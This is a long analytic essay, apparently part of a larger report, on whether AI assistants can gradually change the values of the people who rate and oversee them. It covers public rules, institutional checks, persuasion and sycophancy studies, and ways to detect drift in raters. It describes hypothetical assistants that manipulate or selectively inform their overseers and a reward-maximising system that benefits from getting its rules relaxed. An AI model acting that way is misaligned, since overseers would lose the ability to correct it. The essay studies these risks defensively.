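One objection is the loss of diversity, which Hanson himself worries about. *Our Big Oops* describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones and then a single elite world culture. Less variety leaves fewer alternatives to learn from when a culture goes wrong. If a neighbouring city had kept its votes, the contented residents could at least have compared the two cities.

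Tomašev and colleagues give a numerical example with two groups, one best served by a value of +1 and the other by −1. If social influence is strong enough, both groups end up near 0, which suits neither. In unchanging conditions, the assistants catch up with their users and stop pulling them, so they don't cause this result. Diversity also isn't always worth keeping, since a world in which nearly everyone rejects slavery is less diverse than one in which many defend it.

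Hanson also complains that much of modern culture has become maladaptive, because cultures now face weaker selection while conditions change faster. One of his readers objected that he never explains clearly what "adaptive" means for a culture. If it means lasting, premodern cultures weren't adaptive, because modern culture replaced them. The contented city might last for centuries, so judging cultures by whether they last may give no reason to object to it.

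In the next essay of his series, Carlsmith writes that someone who feared every small difference in values would have to distrust other people, and even their own later self after reading a book. He thinks part of the problem is the prospect of any single agent having complete power. People have never all shared the same values, and they live together partly because they can check one another. By this reasoning, the residents should object to the system's unchecked power even if its current decisions are good. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power isn't enough, because a world divided among many powerful agents could still be terrible if none of them cared about anything good.

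For someone who accepts that values may change, the most direct objection is that people can lose the ability to revise them. This objection assumes only that present values may be wrong, not that anyone knows which values are right. It does require one fixed commitment, that people should remain able to change their minds and act on the change. The residents no longer shared that commitment, so it could have protected them only if they had built it into the city's rules while they still held it. A rule could have let them suspend their power for ten years at a time but never abolish it, so their power would have returned even if nobody had asked for it.

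## Placing the standard in public norms and institutions

The company could protect frankness with a rule, just as the contented city could have protected its residents' votes with one. In January it could require every reply about a serious illness to state the odds of recovery unless the patient has asked not to hear them. Even if Helen cared less about frankness by June, a softened reply that left out the odds would still break the rule, and anyone who compared the reply with the rule could point this out.

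If the standard is a public rule, it doesn't depend on any one overseer's state of mind. A patient who complains can argue that a reply broke the rule, or that the rule is unfair to people like him, without having to show whether Helen's values were better in January or June. A published rule gives both sides a standard they can invoke, which people need in order to hold one another to account.

### Norms for a role

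Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton defend this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They note that someone who rates replies for RLHF usually judges how well a reply follows instructions or whether it could cause harm, not how much she would enjoy it. Her ratings are evidence about a standard, and the system should follow the standard itself. By this account, Helen's June ratings were evidence of what a good patient assistant does, not a definition of it, and the company can discount them if it learns that the assistant's tone produced them.

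The right standard depends on the system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, who admits to being unsure what the user values, leaves hard choices to the user and respects other people's interests. A good assistant also lets the user's values develop without manipulating or restricting them. Role norms don't replace an account of legitimate value change, because applying this last condition to Maria and Helen would still require one.

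Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a system affects should negotiate its norms, and that each norm should rest on grounds none of them could reasonably reject. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. A majority vote would allow it, but the copyright holders may have a fair claim to a veto. Patients live with the consequences of a softened reply, so they seem to have a similar claim against reviewers.

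People may not agree. The paper argues that groups can use separate systems when those systems barely affect outsiders, and that agreeing on a few norms is easier than ranking every possible outcome. Developers could also use the norms people would agree to. This is less helpful here, because someone has to predict what people would agree to, and the prediction may depend on whether it is based on their values before or after an AI system changed them.

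A system might also gain by getting its rule changed. The paper describes a system whose reward R(s, c) depends on the situation s and on the context c, such as the instruction in force. It adds up its rewards over time:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

Suppose the assistant can earn at most 70 points a month under a strict rule and 90 under a lenient one. If it persuades the company to relax the rule at the start of a year, the most it can earn that year rises by 240 points. The paper suggests building systems that compare outcomes only under the same sequence of contexts and have no preference among sequences. Such an assistant would try to do well under whatever rule people chose. It remains unclear how to build such systems at scale. The design would also remove only the incentive to change the overseers, so an assistant could still change them as a side effect.

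### Values that govern change

Aligning an AI system with good norms may achieve little if the institutions around it pursue something else. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants meaningful connection. The recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users and the market responds to quarterly revenue, so the user's original goal gets lost. The paper proposes that AI systems and institutions share richer descriptions of people's values, including why people hold them.

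These reasons could help distinguish an endorsed change from drift. A new value might count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it reconciles two conflicting values. For example, respect can explain when to put honesty before tact. Maria could say that she had overlooked how little patients take in on the day they get bad news. Helen would struggle to name anything she had overlooked unless her assistant suggested it.

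Edelman and colleagues describe one method already in use, moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her that the Bible forbids it, but on reflection they cared about whether she could consult a mentor she trusted. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation, and the method combines their judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and the result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

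This is good evidence that people can accept such a procedure. But a language model conducts the interviews, so it could influence which values people report and which they consider wise. Edelman and colleagues say that how to distinguish moral assistance from subtle manipulation is an open problem.

A more modest proposal is to fix only the values that govern change. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, calls these meta-values and suggests transparency, accountability, reversibility and adaptability. He is concerned with AI systems that keep adapting after release. Developers would store earlier versions so that people could see how a system had changed and return to an acceptable one. He would prevent the system from altering the meta-values but leave fairness and harm open to revision, because what counts as fair or harmful depends on context and can change.

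Van de Poel doesn't apply meta-values to changes in people, but the company could try to. It could publish how reviewers' ratings shift each month, name someone who answers for training on the new ratings, and keep the old ones. Reversibility is the hardest meta-value to extend, because restoring the January assistant wouldn't restore Helen's January values. The company could at least retrain the assistant on older ratings if someone noticed the change and still thought it was a problem.

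### Why a written rule changes more slowly than a rating

Helen's standard changed without her noticing. A written rule has a date, so anyone can compare the January text with the replies the company approves in June. Amending it also requires a procedure, so someone has to propose the change and defend it to people who may disagree.

Suppose a committee of three reviewers, three doctors and three patients must approve any amendment by a two-thirds majority. If the assistant wins over all three reviewers, an amendment has only three of the six votes it needs. But if reviewers supply all the ratings that train the assistant, the change in their views affects the next version immediately.

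Many people also apply the same public rule, including doctors, complaints staff and perhaps judges. If one of them begins to interpret it differently, others can object. The new interpretation would go unnoticed only if all of them changed in the same direction.

These features would also have protected a 1961 rule against telling patients they had cancer. The advantage of a written rule is that people know when they are changing it, whether or not the change is an improvement.

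### The same words with different readers

A rule can also change while its text stays the same. Suppose the company adopts a broader rule: "A reply must not leave out information that the patient needs." Each year, new reviewers learn from the previous year's decisions and ask the assistant about borderline cases. The following figures are invented:

| Year | What reviewers take "needs" to mean | Softened replies they approve |
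|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything that would help the patient plan, including the odds | 10% |
| 2 | The same, but the odds can wait a day | 30% |
| 3 | The odds only if the patient must choose a treatment that week | 60% |
| 4 | Only what the patient asks for | 90% |

Reviewers could defend each step as a small clarification, and Maria might have supported the third reading for good reasons. By the fourth year, though, a patient who doesn't know what to ask may never learn his odds. The committee hasn't amended the standard, so anyone who checks only the text will conclude that it has been stable.

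Edelman and colleagues warn about such interpretive drift. They count OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI among the approaches that store values as plain text. In one of their examples, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam from an AI system that must "be helpful." The system could interpret that as giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts, and the words alone don't determine which.

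They think law does better because it includes precedents and procedures for interpretation. The American constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the ban must draw its meaning from society's evolving standards of decency. This openly allows the interpretation to change, but judges publish their reasons and can publish dissents. The company could similarly keep the January verdicts on fifty replies as precedents for applying its rule, and require a written reason for any later verdict that conflicts with them. This would expose the fourth-year reading, but people would still have to decide whether it was an improvement.

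### What current law and company rules cover

The clearest legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Union postponed this duty through an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

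Article 14 doesn't mention gradual changes in overseers' values. It does require providers to enable awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains. But Helen isn't relying on the assistant's opinion when she rates a reply. She reads it carefully and approves it by her own standard, which has changed. Article 14's stated aims would help more, because a risk to a patient's health remains when a reviewer stops caring about it, though someone must still recognise the risk.

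Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, such harm may accumulate over time, so the ban can cover gradual influence.

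Helen's case would still be hard to bring under the ban. She is well informed, and nobody designed the assistant's tone to manipulate her. A court would also need to know what she would have decided without the technique, which raises the problem of choosing a baseline. The assistant that showed a reviewer only the grateful patients' letters fits the ban better, because a court could more easily find that it had deceived her, but a claimant would still have to prove significant harm. The 2026 amendment added two bans, but neither addresses changes in values. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they concern AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

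Developers' own rules address the subject more directly. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to steer users towards the models' own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selectively emphasising views. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to protect users' independent thinking and to avoid encouraging reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also points out that a model, because it talks to so many people, could affect society more by promoting its views than any one person could by promoting the same views.

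This last point concerns gradual change across a population. But both documents are mainly instructions for how a model should behave, and neither limits how much users' values may change over a year. A model could follow them in every conversation and still produce the slow shift among the 1,000 reviewers who heard the case for comfort last. Anthropic's appeal to reflection doesn't specify whether the user reflects with her earlier values or her present ones. Each company can also amend its own document.

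Outside evaluators could check what AI companies don't measure. They would need records covering many months to notice gradual changes in users' values. They would also need some protection against similar changes in their own values, since they may use the companies' assistants in their work.

### When institutions stop needing people

Public rules protect people only while institutions keep enforcing them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, while companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70%. People influence these institutions directly, for instance by voting, and indirectly, because the institutions couldn't function without them.

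If AI systems do most of the work, this indirect influence weakens, and people may find their direct influence harder to defend. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The company's reviewers could face something similar. While the company needs their ratings, they can refuse to work under a bad rule. If an AI system can rate replies instead, their refusal has little effect on the company, which then has less reason to keep the committee on which they vote.

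The same institutions also influence what people value. Reviewers who came to see the committee as a waste of time might support abolishing it, like the residents of the contented city. Kulveit and colleagues add that for many social systems we have no external reference point for measuring whether they still serve people.

Institutions can correct one another, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because institutions can also corrupt one another. For example, the tobacco industry used its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes. A state that protected people from harmful AI-driven culture would gain power over what they read and watch. Giving citizens more direct control of the state wouldn't clearly help, because a harmful change in their culture would then affect the state more easily. Competition also pushes companies and states to replace people with AI, so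 several institutions may weaken at once.

This argument is hypothetical. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered large oil fields in 1969, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of wealth. But Norway still depended on its people's work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither. The concern about values can arise without full automation, since it requires only that an institution's members rely on AI systems that influence them in the same direction.

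### Separated powers and different overseers

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) models AI governance on the American constitution, with its separate powers, federalism and individual rights. It notes that many lasting checks on power developed gradually and often unintentionally. The company could let reviewers apply its rule, give a patients' council the power to amend it, and send complaints to an outside regulator. Reviewers whose values had changed could then misapply the rule, but they couldn't rewrite it or decide complaints about their own decisions.

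*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) claims that spreading contestation widely slows value drift. It proposes insulating cultural institutions from economic and political pressure, and requiring a supermajority to change the budgets of institutions that work on prevention. The claim seems plausible as long as the bodies aren't all influenced by the same source. If the reviewers, the patients' council and the regulator all used the same AI assistant, separating their powers would do little to stop a shift in values that affected all three.

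The company's three bodies could easily share a supplier. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that failures could therefore be correlated. If each body picked one of three suppliers at random, at least two would share a supplier 78% of the time (7/9). Different suppliers might also train their models in similar ways, which would make the models less independent than they appear.

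Overseers should therefore have different influences as well as different professions. Some could work without an assistant, if the company can still find people whom AI has influenced little. Existing law requires only a small part of this. For biometric identification, *Article 14* forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. But two people who learned their standard from the same system could meet this requirement and still make the same mistake.

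Kulveit and colleagues recommend further protections, such as requiring AI outputs to be understandable to people and tracking how complex legislation becomes. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because such limits reduce AI's benefits and give companies and states a reason to evade them. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) treats imperfect institutions as less of a problem, provided the community they serve can keep correcting them.

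The company could make correction more likely by committing to defend its current reading of "needs" to the patients' council every two years, using the original fifty verdicts, even if nobody had complained. This wouldn't depend on reviewers noticing that they had changed, though it would still depend on some council members being willing to object. It would also take time. *Policy myopia* accepts such inefficiency in order to keep people able to govern. How much inefficiency is reasonable depends on how far and how quickly AI systems change people's values.

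## Evidence that AI systems change people's values

The invented reviewer went from rejecting softened replies to approving them in five months. Most research on real people covers much shorter periods. In a typical experiment, participants talk with a chatbot for about ten minutes and then answer questions about a political issue or a moral dilemma. These conversations often shift opinions a lot, but there is much less evidence that they change what people care about.

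### Beliefs, opinions, moral judgments and values

Four kinds of change are easy to confuse, and each needs a different measurement:

| What changes | The reviewer's case | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | How many patients later ask for their odds | Confidence that a claim is true | Whether she cares about the answer |
| Opinion on an issue | Whether the company should allow softened replies | Agreement with a policy, from 0 to 100 | Whether new facts or new priorities changed her mind |
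| Moral judgment | Whether it was wrong to keep the odds from this patient | Ratings of invented cases | Whether she would judge other cases differently too |
| Lasting value | How much frankness matters to her, at work and elsewhere | Questionnaires about priorities, repeated over time | Whether she acts on her answers |

Any of these can change without the others. For instance, the reviewer who trusted false summaries could start to prefer softened replies while still valuing frankness as much as before.

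### Facts and political opinions

In an influential early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Most people would welcome this change. The result shows that AI systems can correct overseers' false beliefs, although they can also create them.

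Conversations with AI can also change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them of one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, opinions moved 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. When they told it to supply facts and evidence, opinions moved 10.6 points. Giving models information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Appeals to moral values (moral reframing) moved opinions less than the instruction only to be persuasive.

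A year later, the same group compared newer models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the position they heard defended, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

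The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

This pattern suggests that many participants kept their values and applied them to new claims, some of which were false. Those participants would then be more like the reviewer who trusted false summaries than like Helen. The experiments can't rule out a change in priorities, because a single agreement score combines beliefs and values. They also used models instructed to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually aren't.

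AI systems can also influence people without making an argument. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's view, as did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar effect from autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* says that the topics included the death penalty and votes for people with felony convictions, and that few users realise such systems are influencing them.

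One possible explanation is that people work out what they think partly from what they have written. The reviewer's assistant drafts her comments, so if she signs fifty that praise a gentle tone, she may come to see herself as someone who values gentleness, even if nobody has argued for it. But these surveys measured attitudes to particular issues soon after the writing task, so they don't show that anyone's deeper priorities changed.

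### Moral judgments

Judgments about moral dilemmas reflect values more directly, because the facts are fixed and people have to decide what matters more. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that hold regardless of the consequences, and the other from what produces the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

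Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. The two groups had started out almost identical, but after the discussions there were large gaps between them, of 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured moral rules and 0.98 in how strongly they favoured good consequences. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the principles. But participants had discussed these same 20 dilemmas, so some may simply have remembered their earlier answers. A second experiment found differences in how people evaluated social policies, which is better evidence that the influence extends to new questions.

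In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to move the same people's moral judgments in both directions. Fifty-three participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant rated an act above five and for strictness if they rated it below five. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Both changes were still present about two weeks later.

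Despite its title, this study measured judgments of particular cases, and some of the movement has a simpler explanation. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people give them a second time. The comparison cases would not have shown this as clearly, because their ratings began at an average of 5.4. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But the control chatbot avoided moral topics, so the study can't separate the effect of an AI's arguments from the effect of talking the case through with anyone. A deep change in values would probably also have changed how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer, but the effect on punishment was small and inconsistent.

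*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people advised by a sycophantic model about a conflict with another person were less willing to repair it than people advised by a model that didn't flatter them. The sycophantic model's answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to address that person's point of view. Participants still trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

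These people may have valued their relationships as much as before but overlooked the other side of the argument. An overseer could make the same mistake if her assistant described every complaint from the company's point of view.

### A direct measure of values

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values themselves, using a standard questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate from 1 to 6 how much each person is like them. The questionnaire groups values into four kinds: openness to change (OC); self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power; conservation (CO), which covers security and tradition; and self-transcendence (ST), which covers concern for others.

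Values matter relative to one another, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They then calculated how far the person put personal interests ahead of social ones:

personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10.

The weights match the number of questions about each kind of value. A score of zero means that personal and social interests matter equally.

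Two hundred US adults each advised people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner would rather stay. They filled in a third of the questionnaire after each dilemma. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the models to help people think but not to recommend anything or promote any values.

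After these conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the control group, which only read the summary. This is a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), and it came mainly from higher self-enhancement scores. By the end of the next task, which involved no AI, none of the three chatbot groups differed reliably from the control group. About a third of this convergence came from the control group moving towards personal focus, and the rest from the chatbot users moving back.

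This is good evidence that a chatbot can temporarily change people's priorities without trying to, but weaker evidence about what caused the change. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time spent on the dilemma may explain some of it. Each questionnaire also had only three questions about self-enhancement.

All three developers' models shifted people's values in nearly the same direction. The company could therefore give assistants from different developers to its reviewers, its patients' council and its regulator, and still find that all three groups' priorities shifted together. However, Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' value rankings became more alike, which is possible because people can all move in the same direction and stay as far apart as they were.

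Changes in values can last longer than this. Rahman and colleagues cite a review that found small to medium effects across 25 experiments designed to change people's value priorities. One 30-minute exercise still had an effect four weeks later. But these experiments targeted particular values, for example by asking people to write down reasons for holding them. A person's overall ranking of values usually changes gradually, over years.

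### How much remains later

Follow-up results vary widely:

| Study | What changed | Time until follow-up | How much of the immediate effect remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | One task later, same session | No reliable difference from the control group |
| Lyu and colleagues | Moral judgments | Two weeks | 59% for rules, 74% for consequences |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments | About two weeks | All of it |
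| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | One month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | All of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | Five to ten months | 14% |

We can't conclude from this table that moral judgments last longer than values. The moral studies reused the same cases, which makes it easier for people to repeat an earlier answer. News and arguments with friends can change policy opinions over the following months, whereas someone who has given up a conspiracy theory may rarely hear it defended.

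In the longest follow-up, most of the AI's effect had faded, but some remained. Among participants who answered again, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking with an AI raised donations by about 21 pence and talking with a professional canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

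### Conversations outside the laboratory

People in experiments talk about what researchers choose. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks:

- the assistant could distort the user's beliefs about reality;
- the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant;
- the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values.

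A model rated each conversation for these risks, called "disempowerment potential", from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of the human raters' more than 95% of the time.

The assistant risked severely distorting users' beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and each of the other two severe risks appeared in 0.01% to 0.1%. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some of the severe cases, users asked dozens of times who was in the right in a relationship, and the assistant called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the users wanted from the relationship.

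A conversation with potential for distortion may not change the user's values. For example, someone who asks whether she was wrong to shout at her brother may get a sensible answer that she would have reached anyway. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had drafted. They found distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000 and distorted actions in about one in 5,600, but detected no distorted value judgments.

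This last result is weak evidence about whether values changed, because the method depends on users saying in the same conversation that something has gone wrong. Helen would never say so, because she is glad she changed. The researchers also couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they would miss gradual change.

They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got above-average approval. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users' value judgments or actions showed signs of actual distortion, probably because these signs often included regret. So users may give high ratings to influence they don't notice and low ratings to influence they notice and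 regret. A company that trained on such ratings could create the influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe.

The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so it would be useful to check the findings against other companies' data. The researchers have published their prompts so that others can repeat the analysis.

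Longer trials with real users mostly measure something other than values. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The drop in people's preference for confiding in other humans, described earlier, could affect how they live. But it doesn't necessarily mean their values changed, because someone can confide in a chatbot because it is always available and still value friendship as much as before.

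Effects on people's social lives also differ between systems. In a randomised trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over the semester among students given a well-being app than in the control group. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companion chatbots to lower well-being, partly because users spent less time with people. The second study surveyed existing users, so something else in their lives may explain the link. Neither result shows whether anyone came to care less about other people.

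### Studies of people who oversee AI

Few experiments study people who rate or check AI outputs, and those that do mostly measure accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who worked without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in the third. By then, AI help that had been useful earlier no longer made a significant difference. Raters became less accurate when they were shown the AI's judgments and confidence levels. Each rater worked for only an hour or two.

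*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who corrected labels suggested by an AI. Those who liked AI less caught more errors. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't leave a strong or lasting impression of the AI's accuracy, which is some evidence that a brief experience doesn't permanently change how people check a system. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts scored teaching videos alone, then reconsidered their scores after seeing an AI's. The researchers had deliberately changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. This design can show whether experts go along with a wrong score, but not whether their idea of good teaching has changed.

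An experiment on perception comes closer to showing that a person's standard can drift. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of twelve faces were more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of cases where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of cases where it agreed. Working with the AI also made their own judgments more biased. A reviewer's line between frank and misleading could shift in a similar way, although people may be more committed to that line than to the one between sad and happy faces.

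The claim that AI systems change overseers' values is therefore mostly an inference from studies of users, and overseers differ from users in ways that could make them harder or easier to influence. A reviewer follows written guidelines and looks for faults, which should make her more resistant than someone who wants advice. But she sees thousands of replies from one system, while participants in the persuasion experiments had a few short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI could persuade its auditors, but their participants were members of the public discussing government policy.

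### What this means for the competing views

None of these studies shows an AI system changing a lasting value. The extension of Habermas's argument to AI depends on the possibility that AI could reshape what overseers care about, which researchers have barely tested. The evidence justifies looking for such changes but not assuming that they have happened.

Short experiments can't rule out slow change either, because small effects might accumulate. Suppose each conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points, 40% of any shift remains after a month, and repeated shifts simply add up. The total shift just after each conversation would level off at about 17 points with one conversation a month, and at about 49 with four evenly spaced conversations a month. Someone who uses an assistant every working day is much closer to the second case. Real shifts probably shrink as people's opinions approach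 the end of the scale or as they tire of the arguments, and none of the persuasion experiments tested months of repeated conversations on one subject.

There is some evidence that human values are robust, since value priorities moved back within a session and most of the effect on opinions disappeared within ten months. This supports the view that people's values without the system can serve as a standard, because those values seem to survive a brief conversation. It gives less support to the view that human nature will protect oversight by itself. In the moral experiments, shared human needs didn't stop people's judgments from shifting, whether towards strictness or leniency, or towards rules or consequences.

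An overseer with robust values can still give unsound ratings, because a rating also depends on her beliefs and on which of her values she has in mind at the time. A reviewer might usually put frankness first, but not in the ten minutes after discussing a case with her AI assistant. If the company collects her ratings during those ten minutes and trains the next assistant on them, the temporary shift could become a permanent feature of that assistant.

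## Whether a change in the overseers can be detected and reversed

The company could notice that its reviewers' ratings had shifted only if it had something to compare them with. It could use four methods:

| Method | What the company does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dated statements | Asks reviewers to write down their standards before they use the assistant | Reasons and examples that someone else could apply |
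| Old cases judged again | Mixes earlier replies in with new ones | Exact copies, and an estimate of how often people contradict themselves by chance |
| An unexposed panel | Has people who don't use the assistant rate the same replies | Random assignment, and the same training for both groups |
| Different backgrounds or tools | Has patients, doctors and users of other assistants rate the same replies | People who have different influences as well as different jobs |

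### Writing the standard down

People find it hard to state their standards in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, the 2024 study that named criteria drift, participants needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to discover what their criteria were. One participant said the software should make everyone look at 20 examples first. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on this finding with Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria by comparing outputs that got the same score with outputs that got different ones. The company could similarly have new reviewers rate fifty replies without the assistant, then write down what separates those they approved from those they rejected.

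Later changes to these criteria may be reasonable. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* suggests that evaluators may be updating their beliefs in response to what they see. The paper treats this as less of a concern for lay users than for experts, who might revise criteria that are based on professional knowledge just because they like an output. A statement of criteria is therefore more useful if it includes reasons. If Helen wrote in January that patients need their odds to choose a treatment, the company can check in June whether that is still true.

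Asking people about their preferences can also affect their answers. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often construct preferences on the spot, and that their answers depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options. The company should ask the same way each time, and question some reviewers only at the beginning and end.

### Judging old cases again

Developers already use old cases to check AI judges. When a language model judge starts giving a product lower scores, either the product or the judge may have changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Because the items and labels stay the same, a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. In all 60 test runs, the method detected that a different model had silently replaced the judge.

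Li treats the human labels as the standard, but Helen's January verdicts are only her earlier opinions. If her June verdicts differed, that would show that she had changed, but not that she had become less accurate. She might also remember the old replies and try to match her earlier verdicts. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. The company should therefore hide the old replies among new ones.

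People also contradict themselves without changing their standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of annoying phrasing in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 items, and the other for 67. One of them changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. Labels can be much more stable when the task has stricter rules. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that one annotator of medieval Latin documents gave the same part-of-speech labels 99.3% of the time when phrases recurred weeks or months later, though repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

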